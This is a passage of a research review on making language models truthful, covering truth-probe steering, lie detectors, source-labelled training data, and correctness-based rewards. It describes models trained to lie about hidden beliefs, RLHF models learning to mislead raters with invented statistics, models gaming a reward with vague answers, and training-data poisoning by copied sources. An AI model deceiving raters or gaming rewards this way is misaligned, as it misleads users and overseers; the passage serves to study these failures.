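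The results for truth are weaker. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Domain-specific directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.05. The general truth direction, which had worked well as a probe, lowered the log ratio by 0.07. The domain-specific directions had the largest effect on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and almost none where it favoured the wrong one.

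For statistical reasons, a direction can work well as a probe but poorly for steering. For example, one number in a network might contain a truth signal and some noise, while a second contains nearly the same noise but no signal. The best probe subtracts most of the second number from the first, which cancels much of the noise. If the signal is as large as the typical noise and the correlation between the two noises is 0.9, this raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95. But changing the second number doesn't affect the truth signal, so part of a push along the probe's direction is wasted. It moves the first number only 74% as far as a push of the same size on that number alone.

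Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They compared a range of directions between the one that best separates true from false answers and the difference between the averages for true and false answers. They adjusted the strength of the push along each direction so that every push disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The best truthfulness probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 but shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. A developer who reuses the best detector for steering may therefore wrongly conclude that the model makes little use of truth.

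In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards treating questions as ones they could not answer. A wrong answer counted as confident if the model repeated it in at least four of five further attempts, and as uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two. Steering raised the models' abstention rates by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions with uncertain errors, but by only 2 to 5 points on those with confident errors. It rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, even when the model had given the right answer in another attempt.

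The worry about expert style is mainly about confident errors, and steering hardly changed them. One possible explanation is that the model has the correct information but steering fails to bring it out. Another is that the model has learned the falsehood as fact, in which case no steering direction would help, because the activations would contain no correct answer.

### Whether such a state is a belief

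A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector for language models has to detect something like belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. To verify the beliefs, the researchers checked the models' written reasoning and then whether the beliefs carried over to new tasks. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, the three detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, a judge that reads the model's written reasoning, was right 82% of the time, with lies and honest answers weighted equally, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about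 what a model believes.

Some philosophers doubt that language models have any beliefs to detect, often arguing that a system trained only to predict text doesn't need beliefs about the world. Levinstein and Herrmann reject this argument and treat the question as an empirical one. Evolution selected animals only for reproduction, but keeping track of the world helped them reproduce. Keeping track of truth might likewise help a model predict text, as it does when false statements tend to appear together.

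*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the same two philosophers, proposes conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. It should be accurate and logically coherent, work in the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. For simple facts, internal states in the middle layers of current models are fairly accurate and fairly coherent under negation. The evidence that one state works across all subjects is mixed, and the evidence that it guides the model's answers is weak.

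Other accounts of belief do not require any particular internal state. On a dispositional view, someone believes that metformin comes as a tablet if they answer, advise and reason accordingly in most situations. A model could do this without having a single truth direction, as people presumably do. The model in the sycophancy experiment is a harder case, because it gave one answer when asked neutrally and another to someone who claimed to have a PhD. Ying and colleagues treat the neutral answer as the real belief, but a dispositionalist could say that the model had no settled belief.

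A network doesn't necessarily believe a claim just because the claim can be extracted from it. In the toy network of Joshi and colleagues, probes recovered both the true and the false result of an equation, so if extraction were enough for belief, the network would have believed both.

Premise 4 does not depend on how this dispute ends, because developers need a signal that follows truth when the wording or the user's wishes change, whatever philosophers call that signal. The strongest version of the premise, that models represent nothing about truth beyond surface features, conflicts with evidence from probes that handle negation and carry over from geography to logic. The premise holds in a weaker form: nobody has yet shown that a truth signal found with one set of statements will hold up under new wording, new instructions or a new reason to lie, and steering a model along such a signal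 has done little to correct its confident errors. Developers therefore cannot yet rely on extracting the truth from a finished model instead of changing how they train it.

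## Marking claims by source in the training data

If developers cannot reliably extract the truth from a finished model, they could change the text it learns from instead. At present, a sentence from a medical journal and one from an advertisement reach the model in the same form. Under Premise 5, truth should have its own label or signal in training, and a simple label would record who made each claim. Demski and Bengio have each designed a training scheme based on such labels. In Demski's scheme, the model learns what different authors would write, and training then adds an author who tells the truth. In Bengio's, the model infers which facts would explain why people wrote what they did.

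### An author who knows as much as possible

Demski complains that developers train one model to continue text, tell the truth and be helpful without separating these jobs. For example, Claude's assistant voice tends to show up in the stories it writes. Demski proposes three layers, each built on the one before.

The generative layer predicts text like a base model, but also uses an author vector, a list of numbers that describes whoever wrote the document. Training adjusts these numbers to make the author's words easier to predict. If developers know the author, they supply the name, and all of that author's documents share a vector. Otherwise, the model infers the vector from the text. Dates work the same way. If models already infer a persona behind each text, as Joshi and colleagues argue, author vectors would let people inspect and change that guess. They could set the vector halfway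 between two writers, or ask what someone would have written ten years later.

For the truth layer, developers would look for the vector for the most knowledgeable author possible. If the vectors had a dimension for knowledge, they would set it to its maximum. Demski thinks they might have to train the whole network further before such an author could exist. He also requires this author to have access to everything the rest of the system has learned, so its training would include tasks such as "answer as author X would" for every author in the system. The last layer is another author, trained to be helpful, harmless and honest, which relies on the truth layer when it reasons about what to do. Most users would talk only to this last author.

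One reader objected that predicting an all-knowing author would make a model make things up more often. If a user asked, "How many fingers am I holding behind my back?", an all-knowing author would reply with a number, so the model would too, without any way to know the answer. The reader thought the model should instead predict an author who knows exactly what the model knows.

Demski comes close to that advice by requiring the truthful author to report what the whole system knows. He describes this author as real, namely the AI itself, and nobody else in the system knows about the fingers either. If the system assigns equal probability to every number from zero to five, an accurate report would give each about 17%.

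The training he proposes would not clearly produce such reports. Setting a knowledge dimension to its maximum describes someone who knows more than any writer in the training text, and the objection applies in full to that person. By practicing answering as other authors, the model would learn what a physician knows, but not which questions nobody in the system can answer. To learn that, it would need many such questions with "I don't know" as the right answer, and published text contains few because people mostly write about what they know.

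A dimension that runs from ignorant authors to knowledgeable ones may mostly track how much an author sounds like a specialist, which would make it hard to separate truth from style. In *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, Demski similarly warns that if most of the text with author labels comes from academic papers, naming any author could make the model write in an academic style. He suggests estimating the missing labels during training, so that the model cannot infer anything from whether a label is present.

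He also wants the model to be able to recover a label from a text it wrote to match that label, and training would penalise any mismatch. This would detect labels that the model uses inconsistently, but not a "knowledgeable" label that consistently meant "writes like a specialist", since the model could write specialist prose from the label and then recover the label from the prose.

Demski leaves open what the truth layer's training would reward. One inspiration he mentions is logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. He would also allow different truthful authors for users who disagree about standards of truth. Developers would therefore need something besides author vectors to teach a model which authors are right, though the vectors could help it keep track of who is speaking.

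### Turning claims into true records

Bengio's scheme is meant to supply more of what Demski's leaves out. Before training, a program would rewrite every document as a set of true records, a step that Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualisation. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain the principle that even a false statement contains something true, namely that a particular source made it at a particular time.

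The records come in two forms, with a visible difference in syntax so that the model can easily distinguish them.

| Original material | Record | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A web page that says the Earth is flat | This page stated on this date: "The Earth is flat" | Communication act |
| A journal article that says a drug works | These researchers wrote in this journal: "The drug works" | Communication act |
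| Someone saying "Hello!" | This person said: "Hello!" | Communication act |
| A thermometer reading | The thermometer showed 21.4°C at noon | Factual |
| A proof that a computer has checked | The theorem is true | Factual |

Only direct measurements, results of computations that someone has run, and proven statements may enter the data as facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, with its source, venue and date attached. In his talk, Bengio put even the claims of scientific papers in this group.

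The factual syntax also lets people ask the finished model for the probability of a statement in factual form, such as "the drug works", rather than what a doctor or a salesperson would say about it. This is useful only if the model learns to give such probabilities for claims that never appeared as facts in its training data.

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability of a statement after taking all the records into account:

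Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is any accompanying context, Dₙ is the set of n records, and P₀ is a prior, the probability before seeing any records. The prior favours causal explanations with short descriptions. The training objective must reach zero only when the model's answers match the posterior for every query, whereas the next-token loss is lowest when the model matches how often people write things. The paper also argues for a bound on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor, and describes a guardrail that withholds answers likely to cause harm.

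A model could still become very good at predicting who says what without forming any view about who is right. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever a record says someone wrote X, the model's explanation include the variable "X is true". This is a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it directly. A separate component, the Explainer, can propose others, such as that the author wanted to sell something. If X is the only latent variable, the probability of the record is

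P(writes X) = P(writes X | X is true) × P(X is true) + P(writes X | X is false) × P(X is false)

The model can therefore predict the record better by estimating more accurately whether X is true. According to 80,000 Hours, Bengio thinks this forces the network to assign a probability to the underlying claim, even in subjects such as history and psychology, where the data consist almost entirely of things people said.

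### One claim from two sources

Suppose the claim is that a new drug increases grip strength, and 30% of such drugs do (all figures here are invented). Independent trials report success for 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. Manufacturers' brochures claim success for 95% of the drugs that work and 90% of those that don't.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. Before we see any records, the odds that the drug works are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A favourable trial multiplies them by 0.80/0.05, or 16, and a favourable brochure by 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. If the two sources are independent once we know whether the drug works, together they raise the odds to 7.24, a probability of 88%.

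| Records | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| The brochure says it works | 31% |
| The trial says it works | 87% |
| Both say it works | 88% |
| The brochure says it works, the trial says it doesn't | 9% |

In the last row, one document says the drug works and another says it doesn't. A model that didn't use their sources would have no basis for favouring either claim. A model can often identify a brochure from its wording, so labelling the source adds little. The label would help most when a brochure is written like a journal article, because the model could mistake it for one from the wording alone.

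The example also shows how repeated claims can mislead a model. If a hundred websites copy the brochure, a model that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 1.06 a hundred times and reaches a 99% probability that the drug works. A model that accounts for the copying should stay at 31%. Fornasiere and colleagues claim that flooding the internet with "the Earth is flat" would mainly teach their system about the people who say so. This is true only if the system correctly explains why so many pages repeat the claim, so labelling the pages by source is not enough.

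An attacker could exploit this by creating many sources that seem independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that a poisoned record proves only that some source made a claim, which then has to compete with other explanations. Bengio adds that developers must secure the data pipeline, so that a record attributed to a web page comes from that page. These measures would protect against a forged attribution or a crude flood of claims, but less well against a source that builds a good reputation over several years and then lies about one drug. Bengio and colleagues accept that an attack on the program that writes the records, or on the training data as a whole, could still succeed.

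The calculation took each source's reliability as given, but the model has to learn it. With the figures above, 27.5% of trials report success. The rate would be the same if 90% of such drugs worked and trials detected only 30% of those that did. Comparing sources can help distinguish these possibilities. If researchers ran two independent trials of every drug, both trials would report success for 19% of drugs under the original figures, but for only 8% under the alternative.

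The model still cannot tell which drugs work by comparing reports. That would require actual measurements of grip strength. Similarly, consistency alone could not show which answers were true in the toy world of Ravfogel and colleagues.

### What may enter as a fact

Whoever writes the missing algorithm for contextualisation will face difficult decisions about which scientific conclusions to treat as fact. The paper's example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", but that is a conclusion from many observations, not a direct measurement, a computation or a proof. Elsewhere the paper says that scientific theories which people communicate should count as communication acts. Few people would object to an exception for the Earth's orbit, but if developers made many more, they would be putting the scientific consensus into the data as fact, which the scheme is supposed to avoid.

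Measurements raise a similar problem. A biologist who looked through a microscope in the 1920s and counted 48 human chromosomes had made a direct measurement. The record "this biologist counted 48" is true, but "this cell contained 48 chromosomes" is false. The model treats every record as certain, so later evidence can lower the probability it gives to an author's claim, but not to a statement that entered the data as fact. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors of this kind and suggest checks to flag suspicious records, as well as more cautious answers from the model.

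Strict rules would make such errors rarer but leave fewer facts to train on. Bengio conceded in his talk that verified statements would provide little training data for the factual syntax. He answered that the requirement about latent variables gives the model practice with factual statements every time it has to explain a claim. The paper adds that facts usually cause beliefs, and that one fact can explain what many people say in different places. A model that includes the facts should therefore explain the data more compactly than a model of opinions alone.

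That argument is plausible for claims about events that leave many traces, such as a bridge collapse. It is weaker when most of the evidence is people repeating one another. Bengio and colleagues themselves treat it as an assumption that developers need to test.

They also prove that confident errors become rare with enough training. A confident error could be, for example, giving a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%. The proof assumes that training brings the model close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask, which is the hard part. It also measures errors against the posterior rather than the world, so a model trained on the biology of 1950 could be almost certain that humans have 48 chromosomes without that counting as an error.

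These limits reduce how much source labels can contribute to premise 5. Labels can stop a model from treating a claim as true just because many people make it, provided the model correctly explains why they make it, but labels can't supply missing measurements.

### What the factual syntax would mean

Even with perfect records, the model might learn the wrong meaning for "X is true". Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its developers train a reporter, an added component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, but they can train it only on cases where people know the answer.

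The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which reports what the AI knows about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers in training, so the training loss is no lower for the direct translator. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator would report the theft, but the human simulator would answer that the diamond is safe.

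In Bengio's scheme, "X is true" could similarly come to mean "informed people would accept X". Informed people accept nearly every theorem and measurement in the factual records, so the records would fit either meaning, as the labels for truth probes do.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning for the variable would make the data harder to explain, because the same variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, as well as claims by many authors. This is a good argument against a strange or arbitrary meaning. It is less convincing against the meaning "informed people would accept X", which also stays the same across paraphrases and translations, and which predicts people's writing better than the truth does whenever the experts are wrong.

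The paper suggests testing the meaning, for example by asking about the same claim in both forms, or by rewording and translating it. Bengio said in his talk that he had arguments against such a drift in meaning but could not completely rule it out. He proposed checking whether the variables mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. That could reveal an unusual meaning, but an ordinary model has learned from the same human writing and might share the drift towards accepted opinion. A harder test would be to train the model only on records from before some date and then ask it about expert beliefs that later measurements overturned.

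Bengio does not claim to have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the talk he settled for a weaker property, that people can trust the model when it is confident, though it may not tell them everything it knows. This guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. It also depends on the factual syntax keeping its intended meaning, so it cannot answer the worry about human simulators.

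LawZero has not yet shown that the scheme works. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, and the July paper lists tests of contextualisation as future work. It also says developers should not start from an existing language model, because the scheme requires training only on contextualised data. Fine-tuning an existing model on such data could still give early evidence of whether the approach improves accuracy.

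### Experiments with labels and grounded text

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested parts of the idea in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2023). They gave famous people made-up names and trained a model on definitions of those names. One random string marked definitions that agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, and another marked definitions that did not. They then trained the model on new definitions, without any questions about them. The model later made more use of the new definitions marked with the first string, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

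The strings had no meaning, so the model must have learned during training which one marked reliable claims. This supports Bengio's expectation that a model can weigh sources by their record. But "reliable" in this experiment meant consistent with the rest of the training text, which may itself be false.

Developers can also avoid doubtful sources altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from passages in 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Most of it consists of questions, answers and written-out reasoning. One row in five is meant to contain a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to answer everything. Such rows are the kind of practice Demski's truthful author would need for the question about the fingers.

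The researchers trained three models of the same design, each with 600 million weights, on SYNTH, English Wikipedia and educational PDFs respectively. They then briefly trained the Wikipedia and PDF models on conversations and exam questions. The SYNTH model still scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

An accurate source cannot explain SYNTH's whole advantage, since Wikipedia itself was one of the comparisons. The form of the data probably matters a good deal, as SYNTH consists largely of the kind of tasks that appear in tests. When the researchers removed the reasoning from SYNTH but kept the questions and answers, the score on TruthfulQA fell by 9.1 points, while factual recall hardly changed. The reasoning includes symbols for how certain each step is, which may have helped, but the experiment did not test them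 separately. *It's All Training* is therefore better evidence for training models to reason and hedge than for marking claims by source.

A label can also make a model act on falsehoods. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model to accept any claim placed in a "facts" tag, because safety researchers sometimes need to test how a model behaves when it holds a false belief. They generated about ten thousand false claims and, for each one, had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assumed it was true. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to predict each document after seeing its claim in the tag.

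Afterwards they put new false claims in the tag and asked the model simple questions about them. An answer counted as belief if it relied on the claim and did not mention the tag or the prompt as its source. The original model's answers met this standard 9% of the time, rising to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. One answer from the trained model cited a made-up authority for the false claim and called the true version outdated.

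In the study's other belief tests, when the original model went along with a claim, it almost always said where the claim had come from. The low starting figure therefore doesn't mean that it rejected nearly all the claims. Training partly taught the model to drop the attribution, the reverse of what contextualisation is meant to do. The belief was also shallower than in models that Sutradhar and Roger trained directly on a single false claim, and it gave way more often when a user challenged the answer.

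Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the claims as false. They used a tool that translates activations from the middle of the network into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared much more often for the original model than for the trained one, which processed tagged falsehoods much as it processed true statements. A developer who relied on this tool to detect mistakes in the factual records might therefore miss them.

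The trained model had learned that documents agree with whatever is in the tag, so the tag's name gave it no protection against falsehoods. In Bengio's scheme, a model could learn the same thing if the program often recorded false claims as facts. More encouragingly for labels, the model trained with the tag in the study could still distinguish real people, places and things from fictional ones nearly as well as before, while models trained on a false claim without a tag lost much of this ability. The tag may have kept the false claims separate from the rest of what the model had learned. But the training with the tag also included ordinary answers from the original model, which could have preserved the ability on their own.

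## Rewarding correctness instead of approval

Source labels change the text a model learns from, but developers can also reward the answers it writes. The reward form of premise 5 is that this reward should depend on whether an answer is right, not on whether a person liked it. This distinction helps only if rewarding approval also rewards something besides correctness, and if developers can measure correctness without relying on someone's impression.

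### What approval pays for

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The oracle reward represents what developers really want, such as a correct program. The human reward is the verdict of a rater with limited time. The training reward is an estimate of that verdict by the reward model, a program that scores answers in the raters' place. If raters tend to overrate assertive, flattering or long answers, the reward model will probably learn to do the same.

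Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%. If it learns to defend wrong answers so well that raters approve 65% of them, its approval rate rises to 72.5%. To reach the same rate through accuracy alone, it would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 81%. On hard questions, learning to argue better may be much easier than learning to be right that much more often.

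Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Experienced readers could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, another model wrote Python programs, and students had ten minutes to test each one. The raters did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

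| Task and training reward | Raters' errors, before | Raters' errors, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of such arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

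Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the first setting, raters judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance. The story model learned to invent convincing statistics and to stop contradicting itself mid-argument. The incorrect programs became harder to read but often passed every test raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

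A later re-examination weakens the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the original code and found that the reward models never received the story, so they could hardly score answers for correctness. The model that answered the questions received only the story's first few hundred tokens, which lacked the necessary information in about 87% of cases, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

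Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general chat preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they would be somewhat surprised if cut-off text explained most of the programming result.

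In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defended the setup as realistic because people with little time cannot check a long document either. That is true of some rating work, but the 2024 paper did not disclose these conditions and presented its pipeline as standard. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when the source of the reward cannot check the answer. The model learns to persuade, even when its readers have the story in front of them. The experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

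### Rewarding the final answer

For some tasks, a program can replace the rater. It compares a number with the known solution, runs tests on code or checks a formal proof, and the model receives a reward only if its answer passes. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a reward adds to next-token prediction.

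The main task is parity. Each input is a row of 50 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. In three quarters of the training examples, the answer came immediately after the row. In the rest, the running product after each number was written out before the answer. It is very hard for a network to learn to find the product in a single step, because changing the sign of any one number flips the answer. With a running product, each step requires only one small multiplication.

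The model learned the long method but used it only as often as it appeared in the training text. When the model answered at random in those proportions, its expected accuracy was 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%, and Tsilivis and colleagues measured about that. When it always wrote the most probable next token, it gave the short answer and its accuracy stayed near 50%, even after about ten million examples. They then switched to rewarding a correct final number. Accuracy climbed quickly to 100%, and the answers grew from one number to 50.

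The simplest version of such training keeps only the model's correct answers and trains on them. This keeps all the long answers but only half of the short ones, so the share of long answers rises from 25% to 0.25/0.625 = 40%, then to 57% and 73% in the next two rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the most probable answer becomes a long one once the share of long answers passes a third.

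The model had already learned how to multiply but did not use that method, which is the failure described in the second half of premise 4. The reward changed which of its two learned methods it used. The proof assumes that the training text contains correct worked examples, even if they are rare. Rewards could also fail if they started before the model had learned the long method well enough. With rows of 11 or 12 numbers, next-token prediction alone eventually succeeded, so the advantage of the reward is that it reduces the amount of training needed. Without the reward, that amount becomes prohibitive for long rows.

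### A reward for "I don't know"

For factual questions, a reward for right answers alone encourages guessing, just as Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks do. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, therefore use three values: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability p of being right expects

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

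if it answers. The two-valued reward they compare it with gives −1 to everything except a correct answer.

| Probability of being right | Expected reward for answering | For abstaining, three values | For abstaining, two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 70% | +0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |

With two reward values, guessing raises a model's expected reward even when the guess has only a 10% chance of being correct. With three, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. That threshold is low for medical advice, but developers can raise it with a larger penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, the threshold is c/(1 + c), so a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

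The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In a group of only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions earn above-average rewards and become more likely. When some answers are correct, the correct ones become more likely instead.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from CRAG and supplied web documents with each one. They also varied the reward for abstaining, which moves the break-even point between answering and abstaining.

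| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (two values) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results were much as the arithmetic predicts. Compared with TruthRL, the two-valued reward raised the share of right answers by less than four percentage points and the share of wrong answers by twenty. On a set of hard questions that almost no method got right, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-valued reward was wrong nearly every time.

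Some of the caution reduces the number of right answers. Without documents, the same training on Qwen2.5-7B cut wrong answers from 61% to 13%, averaged over four benchmarks, but right answers also fell, from 23% to 19%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, right answers fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%. Whether the reduction in wrong answers justifies this loss depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

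The choice of checker mattered even more. In the main experiments, a language model compared each answer with the reference. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule-based checker instead, the trained model gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time, gave right answers almost never, and otherwise abstained. They attribute this to the rules not giving useful credit to partly correct or differently worded answers. If a checker recognises only 40% of right answers, a model that is always right still receives an average reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for answering, so it scores higher by abstaining.

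### Checking long answers against documents

A biography or an explanation makes many claims, and no single reference answer covers them all. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) checks such answers against web pages collected for each question. A second language model compares the whole answer with the most relevant passages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

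This binary reward is harsh because a page of otherwise correct detail fails if one date is wrong. Scoring the share of claims that the documents support is easier to exploit. If nine of ten claims are true, the score is 90%, and adding ten trivial truths raises it to 95% without correcting the error. Chen and colleagues compared the binary reward with VeriScore, a score of this kind, and with a language model's rating of overall quality. All three training runs started from Qwen3-8B.

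| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval (chat quality) | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary, no contradiction | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The quality rating made long answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's rating by only 0.1 on a scale of ten, apparently because the rater gave more weight to detail. Replacing human raters with a language model is therefore not enough to reward correctness instead of approval. VeriScore substantially reduced the model's errors but made its answers vaguer, and the model's chat score fell by more than twelve points.

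With the binary reward, the model's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average instead of 30, but nearly as many correct ones, 8.6 instead of 8.8. Performance on mathematics, coding and the other skills stayed about the same. The binary reward also greatly reduced errors in the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose average skill score fell by half a point.

But "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns the same full point as a correct answer, so training on this reward alone would favour it whenever an answer might be wrong. A second term in the training objective, the KL penalty, prevents this by discouraging large departures from the model's original behaviour. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty to a third of the strength they settled on for that experiment, the model earned its rewards with short, uninformative answers. Informative answers therefore depend on a balance between the two terms,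 which developers have to find by trial and error.

"No contradiction found" is also weaker than "true". A false claim about an obscure person passes if the retrieved pages don't mention it.

### Rewards during pretraining

Developers normally apply such rewards after next-token training, when the model's behaviour is already established. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) applies them earlier. The method splits the training text into pieces of 128 tokens. For each piece, the new model tries to continue the preceding text, and an existing, fully trained model judges these attempts against the original piece and, in some versions, a rewritten one. Training then favours the best of these texts over the worst. The new model's early attempts are poor, so at first it learns mostly from the original and the rewrite.

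The method improved factuality by 36% and safety by 18.5% relative to ordinary next-token training when applied to a partly trained model with 1.4 billion weights. A judge preferred its continuations up to 86% of the time. These gains are large, but a model this small has a lot of room for improvement, and the method needs a strong model to begin with.

The judge of factuality is instructed to assume that the human author's continuation is accurate and to look for inaccuracies in the model's version. The reward therefore discourages contradicting the training text, and where that text is wrong, it would count a true continuation as an error. The judge of overall quality is instructed to put coherence before factual accuracy, and before extra training it tended to rate continuations that felt complete higher than ones that fitted the context. The early reward can teach a model not to make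 things up, but it cannot correct a mistake that the judge and the text share.

### Whether a model can check its own facts

If models recognise correct answers better than they produce them, a developer could let a model reward itself. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (*The Future of Facts*, 2026) tested that premise for factual knowledge. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. They then asked each model to produce the answer ("What is the cure?") and to verify a proposed one ("Is this the cure?").

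All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers fell sharply, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers fitted the same pattern. The models could neither verify nor produce facts with little coverage. They could verify but not produce facts with more coverage, and they could do both for facts with the most coverage.

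Self-checking can help in the middle range. Suppose a model produces the right answer 20% of the time and, as a checker, accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16) = 50% are right. But this assumes that it judges its own errors as well as it judges errors from other sources. "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London", and a model's own errors are by definition answers it found plausible. If it accepts 60% of its own errors, only 25% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 20% without the check.

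Updated facts cause a different problem. Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to an invented fact in all the training sentences and continued training. The models began to produce the new answer but also kept confirming the old one, which the new sentences never described as wrong. Such a model would reward an outdated answer as readily as a current one. A developer who uses it as a checker therefore also needs documents marked with their dates, or training text that explicitly states that the old answer is wrong.

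### What the reward teaches

Both factual rewards changed the models' behaviour on questions outside their training sets. Wei and colleagues trained their model only on CRAG, but it also made fewer errors on three other sets of factual questions. On school mathematics problems, its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its right answers rose slightly, so it had evidently learned more than which questions to avoid.

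Chen and colleagues' trained model abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test about little-known people and things, and was right on 40% of those it attempted, up from 22%. When they made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as the 20.2% before training. These results suggest that the reward may have taught the model to hold back doubtful answers without making its best guesses noticeably better. Abstaining is valuable because a user can act on "I don't know", but it gives less protection against falsehoods to which the model assigns high confidence and which its training questions did not cover.

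All these tests also rely on answers that somebody has already looked up. A checker based on the biology textbooks of 1950 would penalise the correct count of 46 human chromosomes. There may be no reference answer for the effect of an untested drug or the cause of a war. Developers who want good answers to such questions have to run the experiment, wait for the outcome or go back to asking people what they find convincing.

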